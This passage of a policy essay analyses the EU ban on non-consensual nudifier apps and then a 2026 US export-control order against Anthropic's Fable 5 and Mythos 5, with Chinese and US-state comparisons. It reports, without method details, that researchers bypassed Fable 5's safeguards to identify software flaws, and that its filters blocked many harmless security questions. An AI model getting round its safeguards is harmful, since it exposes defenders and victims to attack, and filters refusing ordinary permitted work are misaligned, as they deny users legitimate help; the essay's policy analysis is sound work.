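Requiring a defendant to prove anything seems to conflict with the presumption of innocence. The government replies that the defendant knows what precautions he took, whereas prosecutors would struggle to prove that he took none. The European Court of Human Rights accepts such rules within reasonable limits. The government's argument is convincing for a company, which should have records of its filters and consent checks, but less so for a student who put a small program online and kept no notes.

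The government also considered the effect on property and private life, and found the offence proportionate because of the same defence. That part of the memorandum does not discuss freedom of expression, but the EU regulation does. The regulation justifies the interference on the grounds that the ban covers only realistic images of identifiable people, does not apply when they consent, and requires only reasonable safeguards for general systems.

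The British offence is probably narrower than the EU ban in one important way. A reasonable person would not think that a general image model was made for producing nudes just because it can produce them, so a careless provider of such a model could break the EU ban without committing the British offence.

### What lawful users lose

Suppose people use a nudifier to make 100,000 pictures a month, and in 2,000 of them the person shown agreed. Banning the nudifier would stop 49 abusive pictures for each consensual one, and a couple who wanted a nude could still take a real photograph. Now suppose people use a general model to make 10 million pictures, of which 10,000 are abusive. Banning that model would block 999 lawful pictures for each abusive one, including the work of designers and teachers who don't use it for sexual images.

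This is why it makes sense to ban nudifiers and require safeguards for general models. But safeguards can also block legitimate uses. EDRi warns that an overly broad ban could affect sexual health information, research, and adults' sexual expression. The EU ban does not cover nudes of people who don't exist, but with fines this large, some companies will probably block all nudity because that is cheaper than working out whether a picture shows a real person. This would block an art student's life drawings as well as deepfakes.

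Medical uses are easier to protect. Simulations of a patient's anatomy are legal with her consent, and doctors can use AI to make images for diagnosis or treatment if she cannot consent, as in an emergency. Improving the contrast of an existing intimate picture is not manipulation under the ban, as long as the result does not expose more of her body or change any sexual activity shown.

Artists lose a little more, because a satirist who wants to mock a vain president with a realistic picture of him walking naked through his capital cannot use AI to make it without the president's consent. That loss seems acceptable, since he can still make the same joke in a cartoon or a hand-painted picture, though a court might hesitate over a film in which realism is the whole point.

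Other critics think the ban leaves out too much. Soares mentions AI images of the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, in lingerie, which the ban probably wouldn't cover. Some Grok users changed people's clothes instead of removing them, and the ban may not cover many of those pictures either. Researcher Silvia Semenzin gives the example of pictures showing Muslim women without their hijabs, which some women would experience as a serious violation. EDRi argues more generally that for pictures of adults, consent matters, not which body parts are shown.

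A ban on every altered picture made without consent would cover harmless jokes and most political caricature. A narrower ban that lists the body parts an image must not show gives developers a rule they can build a filter around. But a girl whose classmates use AI to make a picture of her in a bikini would have to rely on other laws, though she may be no less humiliated than if the picture showed her nude.

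Köver reports AlgorithmWatch's warning that making developers of open-weight models liable for every misuse would stifle research and leave the market to a few large companies. The EU instead holds whoever removes the safeguards responsible for the altered version. A developer's duty to correct misuse also depends on how it released the model, since it cannot recall downloaded copies. It remains unclear how the rule about "significant technical modification" applies when a user can download a ready-made add-on that someone else trained. If installing the add-on counts as significant, the original developer may escape responsibility even though the user did almost nothing.

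### Why not just punish the user?

A government could prosecute people who make or share the images instead of banning the tools. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalise sharing sexual deepfakes in some circumstances, and Britain criminalises making them.

As with voice scams, though, punishment comes too late for the victim. A court can punish a man for posting a fake nude of his colleague, but it can't make her other colleagues forget the image. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, says in *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală* (2026) that removing content after the harm is done is not nearly enough.

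Many users are also hard to identify, and some are children. Köver notes that nudifiers are so simple that even children can use them. Prosecuting a 13-year-old may ruin his prospects, but he loses nothing of value if the app he used is taken away. One supplier may serve thousands of such users, so acting against the supplier can prevent more harm with fewer prosecutions. This works best alongside prosecuting users, because those who deliberately harm someone still deserve punishment, and prosecution is the only way to stop people who build their own tools.

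### Weak enforcement and sites abroad

In June only eight of the EU's 27 member states had named an authority to enforce this part of the AI Act. Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority told Soares that her office could not enforce the act until a national law gave it the power. Some countries have since named an authority. Germany's network regulator took on the role over the summer and, according to Köver, received more than 40 new posts for its duties. The EU's AI Office deals with systems built into the largest platforms, which should include Grok on X.

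A ban is harder to enforce against foreign sites. Shultz and colleagues found most of the harm on small and often offshore sites, but the EU's strictest platform rules apply only to the largest companies. An anonymous site owner abroad is unlikely to pay a fine of 35 million euros. Markéta Gregorová, a member of the European Parliament, told Soares that compliance would cost most AI providers little because they already have safeguards. That is good for lawful users, but it also means that the companies that are easiest to regulate have to change the least.

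Shultz and colleagues would therefore place duties on the businesses that nudifiers depend on, such as app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain name registrars. A site in the Caribbean can't collect ten euros from a schoolboy in Hamburg unless someone processes the payment. Shultz and colleagues also want search engines to remove all results for a site once authorities have seized it. Neither measure requires anyone to read users' requests to an AI model.

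On the day the ban took effect, the Commission used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep nudifiers off their services. tv3.lt's *ES uždraudė DI sistemas, kurios be žmonių sutikimo kuria seksualizuotas klastotes* (2026) explains that such a request does not mean a company has broken the law, but the answers could lead to an investigation and a fine.

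Making these sites harder to find can help even if some survive. A bored teenager may give up when the app disappears from the store, although a determined user can still run an altered model on their own computer. Philipp Hacker, a law professor, told Entrevue that the ban would make such images harder to create and should at least force large companies to think more about protection. Nobody yet knows how many users will move to another tool.

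Victims still have much of the work to do. Shultz and colleagues complain that existing EU rules rely on women to find and report the images, and set no fixed deadline for removing them. American and British rules give platforms 48 hours. Semenzin also thinks that whoever makes or shares a picture should have to prove the victim consented, rather than the victim having to prove she didn't. The EU ban does something similar for services built to make intimate images, which must be able to demonstrate consent, but it doesn't change the burden of proof when a woman sues the man who shared her picture.

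Semenzin's rule seems right for requests to take a picture down, because an honest publisher can produce a message in which the woman consented, while she can hardly prove that she never did. The rule is riskier for criminal convictions, because a man who had consent may have lost the message that shows it.

### Why this case is easier than most

Each non-consensual nude wrongs a particular person, so a government can act without first estimating the chance of a rare disaster. Victims also do not need a nudifier to protect themselves from other people's nudifiers, whereas a hospital may need a cyberattack tool to test whether its own network is safe.

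Consent separates lawful sexual images from unlawful ones, and a provider can ask for it before making an image. Voice-cloning companies could do the same by requiring a recording in which the speaker agrees to the copy. A patient about to lose her voice could easily provide one, but a scammer posing as someone's grandson would struggle to get it.

The distinction between tools designed for abuse and tools that lack safeguards could also apply beyond sexual images. A government could ban outright a kit sold for fraud, but allow a general voice model whose provider takes reasonable precautions and responds to reports of abuse.

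Requiring consent would not work for a chemistry model that can design both medicines and poisons, because the provider cannot ask the people a poisoner might kill. The provider would have to rely on identity checks and monitoring instead, which a ban on nudifiers mostly avoids.

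## Government limits on models able to hack

The rules on nudifiers separate tools made for abuse from other tools and require people's consent. Neither method helps much with a model that finds software flaws. A hospital's security team and an extortionist may ask it to search the same program, and both want an accurate answer. In June 2026 the US government nevertheless ordered restrictions on two such models, its first known use of export controls on a particular advanced model. China proposed its own export rules four months later.

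### From a voluntary limit to an order

Anthropic voluntarily withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April. The government's first policy for models of this kind also relied on companies to cooperate. President Trump was due to sign a broad executive order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives called him (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

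The version Trump signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, tells agencies to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to help decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Trump also told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, and told the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. One clause states that the section on new models does not authorise the government to require a licence for releasing them.

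A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of approved defenders. Fable 5 went to the public with filters so strict that they also blocked many harmless security questions. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify some software flaws.

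On the evening of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it now needed a licence to let any foreign national use either model, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that to comply, it had to turn both models off for everyone. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

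A business whose software used Fable 5 therefore lost access to the model even if all its staff were Americans. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for programs that had switched to the newest model automatically. Anthropic's older models still worked, so most customers had a fallback. Security teams had more to lose, and over 100 researchers objected publicly that the ban was hindering defensive work, according to Cybersecurity News (2026).

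On 26 June, Lutnick let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his explanation that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress". He lifted all the controls on 30 June. Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on the release of present and future models, and to disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos.

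Anthropic had also trained a new filter. It reports that the filter blocks the technique Amazon found in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter was of a type called "is informed", which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company privately that it needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that usually precedes a general rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department had often sent such letters to companies selling chips or chipmaking equipment to China, but had never used one so broadly.

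Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, described in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Models that can break into computer networks would interest those services. But the order also covered a Canadian hospital and a Japanese bank, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these grounds against every foreigner.

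Lawyers also disagree about whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses its model. The customer sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, while the model stays on the company's servers. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department told companies that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. This suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover remote access, though legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

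The "deemed export" rule raises a further problem, because a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States has legally exported it to that person's country. Tech Policy Press points out that if using a model counts as a release, an export can happen while the model and the user are both in the United States. For example, Anthropic would be exporting Fable 5's technology to Canada whenever a Canadian engineer in Ohio asked the model to check her code.

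Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the government might defend this reading. Foreign companies can train their own model on another model's answers to huge numbers of questions, a method called distillation, so access might amount to handing over the technology. But the deemed export rule expressly exempts finished programs, even though programmers can work backwards from an ordinary finished program to something like its original code. It would be odd to treat distillation more strictly than this kind of reverse engineering.

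*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests a better argument. Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so a model's instructions for a cyberattack might qualify even if the model itself does not. Rozenshtein considered the government's authority plausible, but he wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The letter names the two models but doesn't specify any kind of answer, so this argument fits it badly. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to strike the order down, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's powers.

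### Six questions about the June order

The order could still have been wise even if it was legally doubtful. According to Sacks, whose account of the government's side Rozenshtein summarises, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that someone could get past Fable's safeguards and obtain what amounted to a working cyberweapon. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and reluctantly turned to export controls when the company refused. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export bureau, later told Congress that the order was based on the government's own assessment of the risk, according to S&P Global (2026).

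The government also had a reasonable case for acting fast. If Fable's safeguards were failing, attackers could have done great damage during a month of consultation. Because the model ran on company servers, the government could reverse a mistaken shutdown within days, which it cannot do with a mistaken release of weights. These reasons would justify a short emergency suspension on incomplete evidence, but whether they justify the order Lutnick issued depends on the details.

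**Stated reasons.** Lutnick cited laws but did not tell Anthropic what the danger was, and the company says officials described their evidence only verbally. It was reasonable to keep the details from the public, since a published bypass would help attackers, but that did not justify withholding them from Anthropic. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick for his evidence and offered to hear it in a classified meeting if necessary (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). When he lifted the controls, Lutnick wrote that the government had been ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026), which was too vague for other developers to learn what to avoid.

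**Evidence of added risk.** When Anthropic tested other models on the flaws from Amazon's report, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found them. In one case Fable had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the other models are available, so anyone can repeat the test. If the result is right, the bypass gave attackers almost no abilities they couldn't already get from other models.

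Officials may have worried more about the next bypass. Only safeguards separate Fable 5 from the full abilities of Mythos 5, and Anthropic thinks someone will probably find a general way around such safeguards eventually. But if nearly every model has small bypasses, finding one is only weak evidence of a general one. Suppose officials thought there was a 5 per cent chance of a general bypass. Suppose also that testers find small bypasses in nine out of ten models that later suffer a general one, and in eight out of ten that don't. Finding a small one should then raise the estimate only to about 5.6 per cent, so officials who thought 5 per cent too dangerous should have objected before the release.

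The order restricted access by nationality, which is a poor way to identify criminals. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American extortionist could lawfully have kept his access, while a Canadian nurse would have lost hers. Including Mythos 5 made even less sense, because the bypass concerned Fable's safeguards, and the approved defenders who used Mythos 5 already had a version with fewer safeguards. Rozenshtein adds that a ban on foreign employees could keep out some of the researchers needed to repair the fault.

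**Milder options.** From the beginning, officials could have ordered Anthropic to build, by a deadline, the kind of filter that later helped to end the dispute. In the meantime, the company could have sent every security question to an older model, as Fable 5 already did with the requests it blocked. Sacks says the company refused to repair the fault, which Anthropic denies, according to the economist Tyler Cowen in The Free Press. If Sacks is right, officials had good reason to use compulsion, but they could have used it to require the repair.

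**Equal treatment of firms.** OpenAI kept selling GPT-5.5, which could find the same flaws. Critics suspected a grudge against Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk in February after a dispute over military uses of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, but that does not show why Lutnick issued it. The administration soon appeared to make OpenAI limit the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol too. However, OpenAI restricted an unreleased model in response to a request, while Anthropic had to withdraw one that people were already using, under threat of prosecution.

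The order applied "until further notice", and Lutnick named no conditions for lifting it. Kessler told Congress that letters of this kind do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. The controls lasted only 18 days, which limited the damage. But they ended through a private deal, and a small developer without Anthropic's lawyers and contacts might have waited far longer.

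The order does badly on all six counts, even assuming that the officials behind it were sincerely afraid.

### What the critics would do instead

Some of the order's critics distrust government control of AI in general. Cowen, who discloses that he sits on an Anthropic advisory board, warned that such a move could cripple AI progress. That has not happened, since American companies released much stronger models that autumn, but no one knows how many foreign engineers or investors went elsewhere.

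The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries more about the next order. It objects that the government can withdraw a model without publishing reasons, defining a threshold or offering an appeal, so a president could punish a company whose chatbot seemed too "woke". Anthropic's customer sued within eleven days, so Cato goes too far in saying that a company given no reasons to challenge cannot go to court. But it is harder to show a judge that a decision was irrational if the government won't explain it.

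The digital rights group EFF, which fought the encryption export rules in the 1990s, argues that export controls on software threaten free expression and are easy to abuse. It describes Mythos as perhaps a modest improvement on older technology. That is hard to reconcile with the British government's tests, in which Mythos Preview was the first model to take over a simulated company network. EFF argues more convincingly that rivals were catching up and faced no similar controls. It accepts that real cybersecurity risks may justify limited rules if they are rational and even-handed.

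*The Economist*, in an editorial that Mint reprinted, argues that permanently blocking models able to hack is unworkable, because Chinese developers would match them within months, or a year at most. It also argues that a block would be harmful, because holding back several generations of models would give great power to the few people with access and force everyone else to adapt all at once when the models came out. The editorial prefers a period of testing followed by release in stages, with elected politicians deciding how much risk to accept and technical experts judging whether a model exceeds it.

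*The Economist* suggests giving that technical work to industry bodies under government supervision, as in finance and electric power. Such bodies would know far more about the models than most officials do. But they might judge a large member's product more leniently than a newcomer's, so the supervisor would need the power to overrule them.

Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale for the severity of a bypass. The current proposal scores a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first measure. A scale like this would give officials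 a threshold for acting and companies some warning. But companies should not set it alone, because they would be deciding when the government may shut down their own products.

### Voluntary rules with a threat behind them

The clause ruling out compulsory licensing in the executive order of 2 June limits only what its own section authorises, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers. The Commerce Department therefore did not strictly contradict the order when it demanded a licence ten days later, but a developer who had read the order as a promise not to require licences would have been badly misled.

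Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the executive order. Cato reports that Emil Michael, the vice chair of the White House task force on AI, has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not cooperate. Handing over a model for testing under those conditions is hardly voluntary. The company faces much of the burden of a licensing system without the deadlines, written criteria and right of appeal that a licensing law would normally include.

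On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors what its models can do, including in hacking, biology and chemistry. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor assesses it, and a committee of independent directors makes sure the company fixes any problems.

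The accord does not ban any capability or restrict who can use any model. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that it has no penalties and does not settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories accept that turning the measures into law over time may make sense, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

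Audits could help officials judge a model's safeguards. If an independent auditor had already tested Fable's safeguards by June, officials would have had someone other than Anthropic and Amazon to ask. But an auditor whom the company picks and pays has a reason to be lenient, and the accord has no rules for how the government should respond to a bad report.

### China's draft export rules

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to its export control list, 23 of them in AI. The proposal would ban the transfer abroad of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The rules were still a draft in mid-November, but companies already had to register such exports with the government before making them.

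The draft would ban the export of AI that generates and alters malicious code, but require a licence for AI that helps people find software flaws, which has a defensive use. The treatment also depends on how a company makes the technology available, according to the commerce ministry's explanation, reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

| What a Chinese company does | Position under the draft |
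|---|---|
| Transfers AI technology for generating malicious code to a foreign buyer | Banned |
| Transfers flaw-finding technology that meets the draft's technical conditions | Needs a licence |
| Lets foreigners use a licence-category model through an app or the company's servers | Not a technology export |
| Installs such a model on a foreign customer's machines | Needs a licence |
| Installs it on the company's own servers abroad | Can qualify for an automatic licence |
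| Publishes licence-category AI technology as open source | Can qualify for an automatic licence |
| Shares technology that is already public | Outside the controls |

The American order restricted the kind of remote use that China would leave unrestricted. China's approach fits the ordinary meaning of an export better, and a German hospital could keep using a Chinese flaw-finding model without anyone checking its staff's nationality. But it leaves a large gap in protection against hackers, because a criminal abroad could use the same model through the same servers, and only the company's own safeguards could stop him. An export rule also does nothing about hackers who use the model inside China.

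The distinction between attack tools and flaw-finding tools is like the one between a scam kit and a general voice model. It works for a program built to disguise malicious code, but less well for a general model that can find, repair or attack a flaw, depending on the request. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies to classify a product by its actual functions, its intended purpose and the draft's technical measures rather than its name, though two careful lawyers could still classify the same model differently.

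ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a large general model would need a licence if it meets any one of three conditions: its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it, it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or it is at a "global leading" level. In October no Chinese model was thought to meet the first condition, and only four met the second. The third covers any model in the world's top ten on measures that include general performance, number of uses, training efficiency and safety, so a model could need a licence because it was among the ten safest.

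This makes more sense if the purpose is partly commercial. The ministry talks about keeping AI under human control and stopping attacks on critical infrastructure. ChinaTalk thinks the rules for the largest models mainly protect Chinese companies' intellectual property, while the hacking rules are mainly about security. Both aims can be legitimate, but they need different evidence, because a foreign competitor could profit from a flaw-finding tool without attacking anyone with it.

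As a procedure, the draft is much better than Lutnick's letter. The ministries published their reasons and thresholds, invited comments before the ban took effect, and wrote rules that apply to every exporter. They also promise to remove outdated technologies from the list. The vague third condition would still leave officials plenty of room to favour one company over another.

So far the government has not used registration to stop open releases. *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, from IT之家, cites a state media account's 22 October report that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading Chinese developers, had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. ChinaTalk points out that developers have a reason to publish powerful models before the final rules arrive, because the controls would not cover technology that is already public. The draft could therefore briefly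 speed up the spread of dangerous technology that it is meant to slow.

Some companies have become more cautious instead. Besides the developers that weakened their models' hacking abilities, Alibaba launched its newest Qwen model without publishing the weights, Ding and Anderson report. The timing suggests that the draft influenced these companies, but it may not be the only cause. Tencent's chief AI scientist said that models' hacking ability was approaching the point where it could do real harm, and Z.AI had delayed publishing its weights in August to allow for security reviews, before the ministries published anything. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, considers removing attack material from training a good but imperfect compromise between cost and effectiveness. Removing it will also make models less useful to defenders who need to simulate a realistic attack.

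### Laws that ask for information

California and New York have mostly required developers to disclose information and left them free to release their models. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold above which the Chinese draft would require an export licence. Developers of these models with yearly revenue above 500 million dollars must publish a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and the state can seek fines against those that break their plans. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state and may not punish employees who warn about serious dangers.

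New York came closer to restricting capabilities. The version of its RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing with legislators on changes that made it more like California's law, which has no such ban.

Under a disclosure law, a hospital keeps its tools and nobody has to read what its staff ask a model. Disclosure can also help officials decide later whether a restriction is necessary, because they can compare what a developer promised with what it did. But a law like California's would not have settled the dispute over Fable 5. A bypass that had hurt nobody would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident, so Anthropic might not have had to report it. And if the bypass had been as dangerous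 as Sacks claimed, a published plan would not have stopped attacks while the model stayed online.
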